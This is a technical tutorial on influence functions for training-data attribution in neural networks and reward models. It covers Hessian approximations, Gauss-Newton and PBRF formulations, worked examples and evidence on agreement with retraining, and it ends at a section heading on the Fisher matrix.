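# Approximating the Hessian in influence functions for neural networks and reward models

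## Influence functions and the Hessian they invert

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find which observations a fit depends on most. Machine learning researchers use it to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Given an output, such as a misclassified image or an answer that a language model should not have produced, an influence function ranks the training examples by how much that output would change without each of them. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure these changes directly, but a million examples would require a million retrainings. An influence function needs only the trained model and some derivatives of its loss.

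The influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the model's parameters. The Hessian describes how the loss curves around the trained model. For a large neural network, it is too large to form and often has no usable inverse, so practical estimates replace it with another matrix. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends partly on that replacement and partly on the formula, which has errors even when the Hessian is exact.

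### Deriving the score

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, θ the list of parameters, and L(z, θ) the loss on one example. Training minimises the average loss

J(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and θ* is the minimiser. The steps below follow Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*. Pick one training example z, give it an extra weight ε, and let the minimiser depend on that weight:

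θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + (ε/n) · L(z, θ).

At ε = 0, θ(ε) is the trained model θ*. At ε = −1, the added term cancels z's term in J, so θ(−1) is the model trained without z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/n) · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Since the left side is zero for every ε, its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. Differentiating gives three terms: the Hessian of J times dθ/dε, the gradient of the example's loss divided by n, and ε/n times the example's own second derivatives times dθ/dε. The third vanishes at ε = 0. Writing H for the Hessian of J at θ* and g for the gradient ∇L(z, θ*), what remains is

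H · dθ/dε + (1/n) · g = 0, and so dθ/dε = −(1/n) · H⁻¹g.

This last step requires H to be invertible. Removing the example means changing ε from 0 to −1, so extrapolating linearly from the derivative gives a parameter change of about (1/n) · H⁻¹g.

We usually want to explain a model's behaviour rather than its parameters. The query is a scalar that measures this behaviour, such as the loss on a test example or the difference between the rewards that a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to score answers) assigns to two answers. If q is the gradient of the query at θ*, then by the chain rule the query changes by about (1/n) · q·H⁻¹·g. The influence score is q·H⁻¹·g, which omits the factor 1/n because it is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking.

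The inverse Hessian can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training points. If g points in a direction in which the rest of the data hardly vary, the other points barely constrain the parameters in that direction, and the example's influence is large. They checked this on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 came out as helpful for a test image of a 7 and every training 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images. With H⁻¹, many training 7s were harmful to the prediction.

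A positive score, as defined here, means that removing the example would raise the query. The example is therefore helpful if the query is a test loss, but harmful if the query is something one wants to be high. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, so they put a minus sign in front. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) do the same in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, and in both papers a positive score marks a harmful example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the sign adopted here and mention the flip in a footnote. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gets the same sign by negating the derivative, so a positive score there means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence.

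The sign can be inconsistent even within a single paper. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) defines the score with Koh and Liang's minus sign, then gives the change on removal as the score divided by n, although its own formula implies the negative of that. Scoring an example against its own loss shows which convention an implementation uses. If the matrix is positive definite (the quadratic it defines curves upward in every direction), g·H⁻¹·g is positive, which fits the fact that a model does worse on an example it has not trained on. A negative self-influence then means that the code uses Koh and Liang's minus sign.

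### Three data points, worked in full

Let the model be a single number θ, the loss ½(θ − z)², and the training data 0, 0 and 3. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ* = 1. The second derivative of ½(θ − z)² is 1 for every z, so H = 1.

If the query is θ itself, then q = 1. The gradient of the loss on the example with value 3 is g = 1 − 3 = −2, so the score is 1 × 1 × (−2) = −2. Dividing by n = 3 gives a predicted shift of −0.67 for removing that example. Refitting on 0 and 0 gives θ = 0, a true shift of −1. The estimate is a third too small even though the Hessian is exact.

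The estimate is a third too small because the term that vanished at ε = 0 held the example's own curvature. Removing the 3 from the data also removes its curvature, which lowers the objective's curvature from 1 to 2/3, and dividing −0.67 by 2/3 gives −1. For the mean of n points, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with a thousand points it is 0.1% too small. A large n is less reassuring in a model with many parameters, because a single unusual example can supply most of the curvature in some direction however big the training set is. In linear regression, the true shift is exactly the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h (the example's leverage, here 1/3) is the share of the curvature that the example supplies along its own direction.

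Removing one of the zeros instead gives a predicted shift of +0.33, against a true shift of +0.5. All three predictions are two thirds of the true shift, so they rank the examples correctly even though each is too small. Many tests of influence estimates compare ranks for this reason.

A curved query adds another error. Suppose the query is the loss on a held-out point at 2, so that q = 1 − 2 = −1 and the score for the 3 is (−1) × (−2) = +2. The predicted rise in loss is 0.67, but the actual rise is 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The underestimated shift in θ accounts for 0.33 of the 0.83 gap, and the curvature of the query accounts for the other 0.5. The predicted sign is still correct, because including the 3 in training lowered the loss on the held-out 2.

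### Why neural networks break the formula

The Hessian's size is the obvious obstacle to inverting it. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters. For a billion parameters, p³ alone is 10²⁷.

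Even with unlimited computing power, the Hessian's eigenvalues can cause problems. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one direction in parameter space, and the inverse Hessian multiplies the part of the gradient along that direction by one over the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 therefore magnifies its part of the gradient ten thousand times, and an eigenvalue of exactly zero means the matrix has no inverse. A negative eigenvalue causes a subtler problem. The loss curves downward along that direction, so the trained model is at a maximum there instead of a minimum, and the formula calculates how that maximum moves, even though actual training would move the model away from it.

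Both near-zero and negative eigenvalues occur in practice. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern in trained networks of a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports negative eigenvalues in the Hessian both before and after rescaling by the optimiser's preconditioner. After rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger at 1,024.

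The evidence is thinner at the largest scale. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of an OpenAI open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and finds extremely large negative eigenvalues. But the estimate comes from ten iterations of an approximate method on short Wikipedia passages, and the paper describes its plot of the spectrum as only indicative because the model's training data are unknown. Influence scores require the Hessian of the loss on the training data, and its spectrum could be different.

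The derivation also assumed that θ* is a minimum. Engineers usually stop training before reaching one, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the condition that the derivation differentiates does not hold. Koh and Liang's small image network had not converged after 500,000 iterations; another 500,000, each a full pass over the training set, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. A network with more parameters than data points also typically has many minima, so the model produced by retraining without z depends on where the retraining starts.

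### Making the score computable, and checking it

Damping is the standard fix for near-zero and negative eigenvalues. It adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inversion, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. With λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 magnifies its part of the gradient about 99 times instead of 10,000. If some eigenvalues are negative, λ has to exceed the size of the most negative one by a clear margin, since a λ close to that size would leave an eigenvalue near zero. Damping also changes what the score measures, because it is equivalent to penalising movement away from the trained parameters.

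When H is too large to invert, influence scores can be computed without forming the inverse. Computing a score requires only the vector H⁻¹q, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product. Iterative methods can approximate this vector by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient. Each query requires only one inverse-Hessian-vector product, whose inner product with each training example's gradient gives that example's score.

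Leave-one-out retraining checks an influence score directly by training the model again without one example and measuring the change in the query that the score is meant to estimate. To save time, researchers often restart from the trained parameters instead of from scratch. In large networks, the randomness of training can obscure the effect of a single example.

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing many training examples at once. Computing it involves retraining the model on random subsets of the training data, predicting the query's value for each subset by summing the scores of the examples left out (under the sign convention used here), and taking Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual values. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the measure, uses subsets of half the training set and averages several models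 per subset to reduce noise. *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution methods, defines the score formally.

### From robust statistics to the charge of fragility

The name goes back to Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" as a guide to how sensitive a statistic is to small changes in the data. Over the following decade, R. Dennis Cook and others used similar ideas to build tools for finding influential observations in regressions. The problems were tiny by present standards. Koh and Liang cite one with 24 observations and 10 parameters, which could easily be solved exactly.

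Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning by computing inverse-Hessian-vector products instead of the inverse itself. On a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, their estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining. They then tried a 2,616-parameter convolutional network that had not converged. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. Across the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

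They also used the scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a set of 20,000 hospital patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The resulting model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such error, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the cause.

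Basu and colleagues concluded that this success mostly does not extend to other networks. They first tested the Iris data, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, on a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. When training included weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and even with damping of 0.001 the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On the MNIST digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

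Two of their results affect how to interpret other validations. On Koh and Liang's type of network, the agreement held for the most influential training images but dropped sharply for images further down the ranking, so a high correlation over the top 100 is not evidence of agreement for the rest. On the ImageNet photographs, where the correlations were below 0.15, two more passes over the full training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.679 even though no example had been removed, so such retraining is a poor way to measure the effect of one photograph in 1.2 million.

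Later work has mostly accepted these results but disputed what they mean. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the difference to statistical rigour, since Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests for the effect of model size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they also saw the correlations collapse as networks grew, which they attribute to the validation procedure. Even in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the test loss jumped during retraining, a sign that the model had left its original minimum. An estimate based on the curvature at that minimum cannot describe the model once it has moved away.

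*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The three parts due to the starting point of the retraining, the damping, and stopping training before it reached a minimum outweighed the errors from linear extrapolation and from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Solving the same damped equations more accurately would therefore have closed little of the gap to leave-one-out retraining. The Iris results of Basu and colleagues are consistent with this, since their estimates for the network without weight decay were poor even with an exact Hessian.

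## Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

A Hessian with negative eigenvalues needs heavy damping, which removes much of the curvature information that distinguishes an influence score from a plain inner product of gradients. The usual solution is to drop the part of the Hessian that can have negative eigenvalues, which leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix G. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses G with damping for models of up to 52 billion parameters, and most methods that need less compute approximate G instead of the Hessian.

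Two separate arguments support replacing H with G. The first is that G is close to H, which holds under conditions that large networks only partly meet. The second, from Bae and colleagues, does not require G to be close to H. They argue that a damped score computed with G is the derivative of a well-defined quantity, though that quantity is not the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

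Let f(x; θ) be the model's outputs on input x, for example the logits (the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities), and let ℓ(u, y) be the loss of outputs u against label y. The loss on example i is then L(zᵢ, θ) = ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), and by the chain rule its gradient is

gᵢ = Dᵢᵀeᵢ.

Here Dᵢ is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per output, and eᵢ is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For the squared loss ½(u − y)², eᵢ is the prediction minus the target. For cross-entropy, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct label. In both cases eᵢ is zero when the prediction is exactly right, so we can call it the output error.

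Both Dᵢ and eᵢ depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms. Hong and colleagues write the average over the training set as

H = (1/n) Σᵢ DᵢᵀCᵢDᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(xᵢ; θ) = G + R,

where Cᵢ holds the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and ∇²fₖ holds the second derivatives of the k-th output with respect to the parameters.

G is the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the parameters. R is the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by their errors. If raising an output would lower the loss, its error is negative, so the output adds negative curvature to H in any parameter direction where it curves upward.

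G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are. For any direction v, v·G·v is the average of (Dᵢv)·Cᵢ·(Dᵢv), and convexity makes each of those terms zero or positive. Any positive λ therefore makes G + λI invertible. Hong and colleagues note that R can add curvature of either sign, so discarding it also discards information about the loss.

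### A network with two weights

Take f = w₁w₂ with squared loss ½(w₁w₂ − t)², one training example with target t, and w₁ = w₂ = 1. The output is 1 and the output error is 1 − t. The derivatives of f with respect to the two weights are (1, 1), and its second derivatives are 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. With a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

G = [1, 1; 1, 1], R = (1 − t) · [0, 1; 1, 0], H = [1, 2 − t; 2 − t, 1].

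If the target is 0.5, H has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, while G has 2 and 0. In both matrices, the larger eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, 1), in which both weights grow together, and the smaller to (1, −1), in which one grows as the other shrinks. Changing the weights to 1 + s and 1 − s gives an output of 1 − s², which is closer to 0.5 than 1 is, so the loss falls for any small s, positive or negative. The negative eigenvalue is entirely due to the error that training has not yet removed.

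H and G differ even along (1, 1), where both have positive curvature. The curvature in that direction is 2.5 under H and 2 under G. In this network, every loss gradient and the gradient of the output point along (1, 1), so scores for a query about the output are divided by this curvature and are 25% larger under G.

If the target is 1, the output error is zero and H = G, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Neither matrix has an inverse, because every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly and the loss is flat along that curve. So G needs damping even when it equals H.

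### When the two matrices agree

R is small if the output error is near zero on every training example, since each term of R has an error as a factor. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the errors can still be large because the gradients of different examples can cancel. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts θˣ, and the training data are x = 1 with target 0 and x = 2 with target 1.5. At θ = 1 the errors are 1 and −0.5, the two gradients are 1 and −1, and θ = 1 is a strict local minimum. H is 2 there and G is 2.5, so every score computed with G is 20% too small.

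As training reduces the errors, R shrinks and G becomes more accurate, but the training gradient g = Dᵀe also shrinks. At exactly zero error every influence score is zero, and close to that point small numerical errors can determine the ranking. The relative accuracy of the score still improves as R shrinks, provided that the damping stays fixed.

Errors can also cancel within R. If the two-weight network has targets of 0.5 and 1.5, the errors are 0.5 and −0.5. Both multiply the same matrix of second derivatives, so R is zero. The same happens in a classifier if many examples share an input and the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of their labels. A language model can have large errors because many words could follow a given text. But most long contexts occur only once in the training data, so these errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

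A second condition is that the outputs are linear in the parameters. Every ∇²fₖ is then zero, so H = G regardless of the errors. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, as does a deep network in which only the last linear layer is trainable.

Very wide networks are approximately linear in their parameters near initialisation. Hong and colleagues cite the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a first-order expansion around the initial parameters describes the outputs throughout training, given a suitable initialisation and a small learning rate. A wider version of the two-weight network shows why width helps. Let f = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ, where each of the m pairs of weights starts at +1 or −1. The squared length of the gradient of f is 2 for every m, so with one training example the nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix G is always 2. The eigenvalues of R, the part of the Hessian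 that G omits, are ±e/√m, where e is the prediction error. With an error of 0.5, they are ±0.5 for a single pair of weights and ±0.005 for ten thousand pairs.

In that example, however, G is zero in all but one of the 2m directions. In the others, even a small R is larger than G, so the two damped matrices have similar inverses only if λ is large compared with R. Networks also leave this regime when training substantially changes their internal features, as it usually does in practice.

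A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. The output's second derivatives within a layer are therefore zero, except at the kinks, but those between layers need not be. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with the output w₂·ReLU(w₁x), whose only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one. The two-weight network has the same structure, and its H and G agree on the diagonal but not off it. So for a ReLU network, a method that uses only the within-layer blocks loses nothing by replacing H with G, although it omits the between-layer blocks of both matrices. A transformer has softmax attention and usually smooth activations, so H and G generally differ even within its layers.

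### Bounding the residual term

The formula for R gives a bound on the difference between the matrices. Let ‖A‖ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A, let ‖eᵢ‖₁ be the sum of the absolute output errors on example i, and let M be the largest value of ‖∇²fₖ(xᵢ; θ)‖ over all training examples and outputs. By the triangle inequality,

‖H − G‖ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ |eᵢₖ| · ‖∇²fₖ(xᵢ; θ)‖ ≤ M · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖₁.

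For squared loss with a single output, the mean absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so the bound becomes M√(2J), where J is the average training loss without the weight-decay penalty. (Weight decay adds a constant to the diagonal of H, and the same constant should be added to the diagonal of G.) For cross-entropy, ‖eᵢ‖₁ = 2(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the correct label. Since 1 − pᵢ is at most −log pᵢ, the bound becomes 2MJ.

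In the two-weight network with target 0.5, M is 1 and the error is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, exactly the size of R. For the model that predicts θˣ, M is 2 and the mean absolute error is 0.75, so the bound is 1.5, while the true difference is only 0.5. For a language model, the bound may be of little use. M is unknown, and if the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.3 on average, the mean of ‖eᵢ‖₁ is 1.4, not far below its maximum of 2. Measuring R directly is more informative. Subtracting a Gauss-Newton-vector product from a Hessian-vector product gives Rv for any vector v, and repeating this multiplication (power iteration) estimates ‖R‖ without forming either matrix.

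A bound on ‖R‖ also limits how negative the Hessian's eigenvalues can be. G has no negative eigenvalues, and adding R to get H moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖R‖, so no eigenvalue of H is below −‖R‖. If λ is larger than ‖R‖, then H + λI is positive definite, just as G + λI is, and the remaining reasons to use G are that it takes less computation and is more convenient.

The bound has to use the errors on individual examples. Optimisation researchers sometimes assume a bound based on the average gradient instead. For example, in *Adaptive Regularized Newton Method with Inexact Hessian*, Shestakov, Bashirov and colleagues (2025) assume that the error in the approximate Hessian is at most a constant times a power of the gradient's norm, and report that this holds in experiments for most widely used approximations. This assumption does not always hold for the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the θˣ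 example, the average gradient is zero at the minimum, so the assumed bound is zero, but H and G differ by 0.5.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The second argument starts from a model whose training stopped short of a minimum, at parameters θˢ. Further training without z would change the model mainly because it is further training, and only slightly because z is missing. Bae and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with one that θˢ minimises by construction. They build it from the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent:

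Bᵢ(u, uˢ) = ℓ(u, yᵢ) − ℓ(uˢ, yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(uˢ, yᵢ)·(u − uˢ).

The divergence is zero at u = uˢ and never negative. For squared loss it equals ½(u − uˢ)². For cross-entropy it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The label cancels in both cases, so the divergence depends only on the old and new predictions.

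The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

θᴮ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ Bᵢ(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) + (ε/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖².

At ε = −1, the middle term favours parameters with a higher loss on z. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set, and the last penalises changes to the parameters. The PBRF therefore gives the model that results from raising the loss on z while otherwise staying as close as possible to the trained model.

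Deriving the score from this definition takes the same steps as before. At ε = 0, the first and last terms are never negative and both vanish at θˢ, so θˢ is the minimiser whether or not training had converged. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition with respect to ε requires the Hessian of this new objective at θˢ, and the split into a Gauss-Newton part and a residual part applies to it too. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the outputs is ∇ℓ(u, yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(uˢ, yᵢ), which is zero at uˢ. Every output error in the new objective is therefore zero, and its residual term vanishes. Its second derivatives with respect to the outputs are the same Cᵢ as in the original loss. The Hessian is exactly G + λI, and so

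dθᴮ/dε = −(1/n) · (G + λI)⁻¹g.

Moving ε from 0 to −1 and multiplying by the query gradient gives a predicted change of (1/n) · q·(G + λI)⁻¹·g, which is the damped Gauss-Newton score divided by n.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also derives the result by the implicit function theorem, which justifies differentiating the zero-gradient condition. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped score as the exact influence for the PBRF, with no approximation involved. That is correct for the derivative at ε = 0, but removing a whole example still requires extrapolation. Bae and colleagues take a slightly different route. They replace the outputs with a first-order expansion and the loss with a second-order one, and show that the damped score gives the exact minimiser of the result. (Their printed expansion lacks the factor of ½ that the minimiser needs in order to contain G instead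 of 2G.)

To see how this changes the answer, suppose we fit a mean θ to the three data points 0, 0 and 3 with λ = 0, and stop training at θ = 0.4, short of the minimum at 1. The table gives the change in θ under several definitions of removing a point.

| Definition of the effect | Removing the 3 | Removing one 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on to the new minimum, measured from 0.4 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| The same, minus the effect of training on with all three points | −1.0 | +0.5 |
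| PBRF | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| Influence score divided by n | −0.87 | +0.13 |

A zero appears to matter more than the 3 under the first definition, but 0.6 of its 1.1 change would have happened with the full data anyway. The PBRF ranks the 3 first, as in the second row, but the sizes differ because the PBRF uses gradients at 0.4 instead of at the minimum. The influence score is two thirds of the PBRF, as in the converged case.

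### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

Bae and colleagues measured their five sources of disagreement along a chain of training objectives that runs from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate. Each step in the chain changes one thing:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining starts from θˢ instead of from the original random parameters.
- **Proximity gap:** the objective gains the damping penalty (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖².
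- **Non-convergence gap:** the Bregman divergence replaces the training loss, which gives the PBRF.
- **Linearisation error:** expansions around θˢ replace the network and the loss.
- **Solver error:** an iterative algorithm called LiSSA solves the resulting linear equations approximately.

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set before and after each step. Output scales differ between models, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

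| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
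| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Only the last two columns separate the influence estimate from the PBRF, and for most of these networks they are tiny. The most relevant exception for language models is the transformer, which had only two layers and whose linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap. The sum of the five distances is only an upper bound on the total disagreement, because the steps can partly cancel.

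The predicted changes in test loss show the same pattern. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the actual changes was 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from θˢ, and 0.99 with the PBRF. Each model had 20 deletions, so a rank correlation of 0.35 could easily be due to chance. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52 but the linear correlation was 0.93, so a few examples with large effects probably account for much of the linear correlation.

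Bae and colleagues repeated part of this with H in place of G. On four datasets, the rank correlations with the PBRF fell from 0.91–0.94 to 0.71–0.88, as expected, since the PBRF's own Hessian contains G. The estimates predicted retraining poorly with either matrix.

More weight decay reduced all five sources of disagreement, and wider networks had less linearisation error. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. The close match between influence scores and the PBRF is therefore evidence about removing single examples, and does not carry over to tests that delete half the training set.

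### Influence functions without convexity

Bae and colleagues give up leave-one-out retraining as the target. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) keeps it, but defines the effect of removing z as a change in the distribution of trained models. The initial weights and the order of the batches are random, so training twice on the same data gives two different models, and a single model trained without z is one draw from a distribution.

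Contrary to a common belief, the basic influence function formula does not need a convex loss. It gives the shift of any strict local minimum where the Hessian is invertible. But over-parameterised networks need a further argument, because their minima have flat directions, as the curve w₁w₂ = 1 shows, and the Hessian is not invertible there.

That argument follows the training run itself. Hold the random choices fixed and let rₜ be the response after t steps, meaning the derivative of the parameters with respect to a reduction in the weight of z. Each step of stochastic gradient descent updates it by

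rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + ηgₜ,

where η is the step size, Hₜ is the Hessian on the current batch, and gₜ is the contribution of z to the batch gradient, which is zero if z is not in the batch. Computing the response this way is called unrolled differentiation. With a single parameter, constant curvature h and an average contribution of g/n, the response settles at g/(nh) if h is positive and η is small. That is the influence formula. If h is zero the response keeps growing for as long as g is nonzero, and if h is negative it grows exponentially.

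Their theorem extends this to networks. If a run converges to a local minimum, its response approaches H⁺g (up to the factor 1/n) plus some component in the flat directions of the loss. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The loss need not be convex, but other assumptions apply. Besides smooth losses and bounded parameters, the theorem assumes that:

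- the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate;
- the gradient of z has no component in the flat directions;
- the nonzero eigenvalues of H stay clear of zero;
- gradient descent approaches the minima fast enough.

In the two-weight network, the flat direction at (1, 1) is (1, −1) and every loss gradient points along (1, 1), so the condition on the gradient of z holds. The assumption about eigenvalues is harder to accept for large networks, where many eigenvalues lie near zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions correlated at about 0.9 with those from unrolled differentiation. The query gradients had almost no component in the flat directions, so the part of the response that the formula misses hardly affected the predictions.

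A second theorem treats the final parameters as a sample from a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-loss parameters are more probable. As the temperature goes to zero, the samples concentrate on the global minima, and the best small shift for turning this distribution into the one for the reweighted loss moves each sample in proportion to H⁺g. The theorem requires the loss on z to be the same at every global minimum, so it does not cover cases where some global minima fit z and others do not.

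The distributional view suggests that noise may explain the low correlations with retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models very slightly, so retraining a single model per deletion mostly measures noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than invalid, and illustrate that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well. If noise is the cause, the near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch in Bae and colleagues do not show that influence functions estimate the wrong thing. Averaging many retrained models per deletion would help to distinguish between these explanations.

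However, the PBRF supports using the inverse of G + λI, while the distributional theorems of Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the pseudoinverse of the true Hessian. In the θˣ example, the response of a long training run contains a factor of 1/2, while Gauss-Newton gives 1/2.5. Those theorems support a damped Gauss-Newton score only if R and λ are both small compared with the eigenvalues that matter to the query.

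### What the change of target gains and loses

The PBRF and leave-one-out retraining have the same solution if the outputs are linear in the parameters, training has reached the minimum, and λ is zero, because the average Bregman divergence then equals the training loss up to a constant. This is why logistic regression with light damping shows no measurable gaps in the table.

For other networks, the main gain is a target that researchers can compute even when the model has not converged. Bae and colleagues computed this target, the PBRF, by training from θˢ for half the original number of epochs rather than retraining from random weights. Developers of faster solvers can compare their results with the PBRF and attribute the difference to the solver or to linearisation. The PBRF also suits questions about the current model, such as which examples to check for wrong labels. In a test on MNIST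 where 10% of the training examples had random labels, inspecting the 20% with the highest PBRF self-influence found over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions did similarly well. The only baseline was random inspection, which would find about 20%.

A high score no longer supports the claim that the model would have behaved differently if the example had never been in the training data. For several networks in the table, the largest gap is the warm-start gap, which is the difference between editing a trained model and training a new one. People deciding whether to filter a dataset before the next training run, or whether a document caused a harmful answer, usually want to know about the new one. The non-convergence gap matters less, since most users don't want to measure the effect of extra training. The proximity gap depends on λ, so two researchers who choose different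 values of λ are estimating different quantities.

The evidence is also partly circular. By design, the derivative of the PBRF objective is the damped Gauss-Newton score, so a correlation of 0.99 between them shows only that the extrapolation and the solver work. The mislabelling test is better evidence that the PBRF is worth knowing. Retraining remains the standard elsewhere. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix to ensure invertibility but judges its scores against models retrained without whole groups of examples. It finds that summing individual scores gives poor estimates for groups of similar examples, and that adding a term for interactions brings the estimates substantially closer to the retraining results.

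A user who still wants leave-one-out effects has intermediate options. Bae and colleagues continued training from θˢ twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference, as in the second row of the three-point table. This raised the rank correlation with scores computed using H from −0.14 to 0.53 on MNIST, and from 0.24–0.57 to 0.52–0.75 on three other datasets. Unrolled differentiation goes further by following the whole training run. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it does not require convergence and can capture the effect of batch order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that it tends to work better than influence functions in experiments, but a naive implementation has to compute and store Hessians throughout training, which takes a lot of compute and memory for long runs.

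## Using gradients alone: the Fisher and the empirical Fisher

Computing the Gauss-Newton matrix G from its definition requires the derivatives of every model output, and a language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Two related matrices need only gradients of the loss, which every training library already computes. The first, the Fisher matrix, equals G for the usual losses. The second, the empirical Fisher, has almost the same formula and takes somewhat less computation, but it can be far from both G and the Hessian. Several popular attribution methods use the empirical Fisher, including TRAK and DataInf.

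### One difference, in the labels

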